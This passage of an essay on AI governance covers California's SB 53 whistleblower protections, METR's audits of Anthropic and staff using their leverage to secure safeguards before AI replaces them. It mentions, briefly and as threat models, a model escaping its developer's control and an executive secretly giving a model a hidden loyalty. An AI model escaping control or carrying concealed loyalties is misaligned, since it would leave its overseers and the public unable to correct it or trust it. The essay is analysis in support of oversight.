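California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

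This reduces what employees lose by speaking out, which helps because each person who objects faces those losses alone. It doesn't depend on the employee being hard to replace, so in principle it could still work after the staff lose their leverage.

The law's scope is narrow, though. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Someone who saw an executive quietly giving a model a hidden loyalty might have trouble showing that this met the definition. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but most of what AI staff have protested against, including the Pentagon contracts, was legal.

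The protection also works only if an employee knows something to report. As AI takes over the work, fewer people will see what the company is doing, and the Act does not cover an AI system that reports its developer.

### Outside audits

Auditors could see some of what employees no longer see. METR's work at Anthropic is probably the best example so far of what auditors can and can't yet do.

METR has contradicted Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that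 the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a more awkward discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two, and the public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

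Anthropic gave METR inside access but decided what it could publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, a fair concern but one that outsiders can't check. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had secured the right to disclose them and to say whether its conclusions depended on them.

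Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. If this happens, they could do some of the work of employees who notice problems. But they still couldn't refuse to build anything, and they would look mainly at safety and the pace of research. To detect a planned abuse of power, they would need to examine other things, such as who can give a model instructions, what its training data contain and who has access to versions that don't refuse.

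An auditor who has access only by a company's invitation can also lose it. Laws that required access would remove that problem, and so would contracts with penalties. Even then, an audit has an effect only if a regulator, a court, a customer or the board acts on its findings.

### Promises made while staff are still needed

Staff who expect to lose their leverage could use it now to get something that will last. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe in a similar way. Ruling elites who feared a revolution could promise the poor a better deal, but everyone knew the elites could break it once the danger had passed. Extending the vote was more credible because it was much harder to reverse.

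Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. A term in an employment contract would be a stronger promise, but it would protect only people who still had such contracts. DeepMind's union is asking for the right to refuse work on moral grounds, but that right is valuable only while the company needs its members' work.

Staff would do better to ask for rights that people outside the workforce would hold. They could demand a contract that gives an outside auditor access and lets it publish its main findings. They could also ask for a rule that no one person can order a model retrained or use a version without refusals, and for records of such decisions that executives can't delete and outside directors have the right to read. These arrangements can work without a large workforce. A company that doesn't intend to abuse its power gives up little by accepting them, so it might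 agree to them more readily than to dropping a Pentagon contract.

Norway gives some hope for this approach. It was already a stable democracy with honest courts and a competent civil service when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it has avoided most of what Drago and Laine fear. But its example does not prove that institutions will survive when leaders stop needing people, because the Norwegian state still needed its citizens for nearly everything except the oil.

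OpenAI's own history is less encouraging. In 2023 its board had the kind of formal authority that such a plan relies on, but it lost to the combined opposition of the staff, the investors and the chief executive. If AI could have done the work of the 747 people who signed the letter, their threat to leave would have put no pressure on the directors, who might have stood firm. Losing the staff's leverage would therefore strengthen whoever has legal and technical control of the systems, which could be a board trying to restrain a chief executive or a chief executive who is beyond any board's control.

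It would help to settle who that is before the staff become replaceable, and there may not be much time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and changing a company's charter or passing a law can easily take a year or two.
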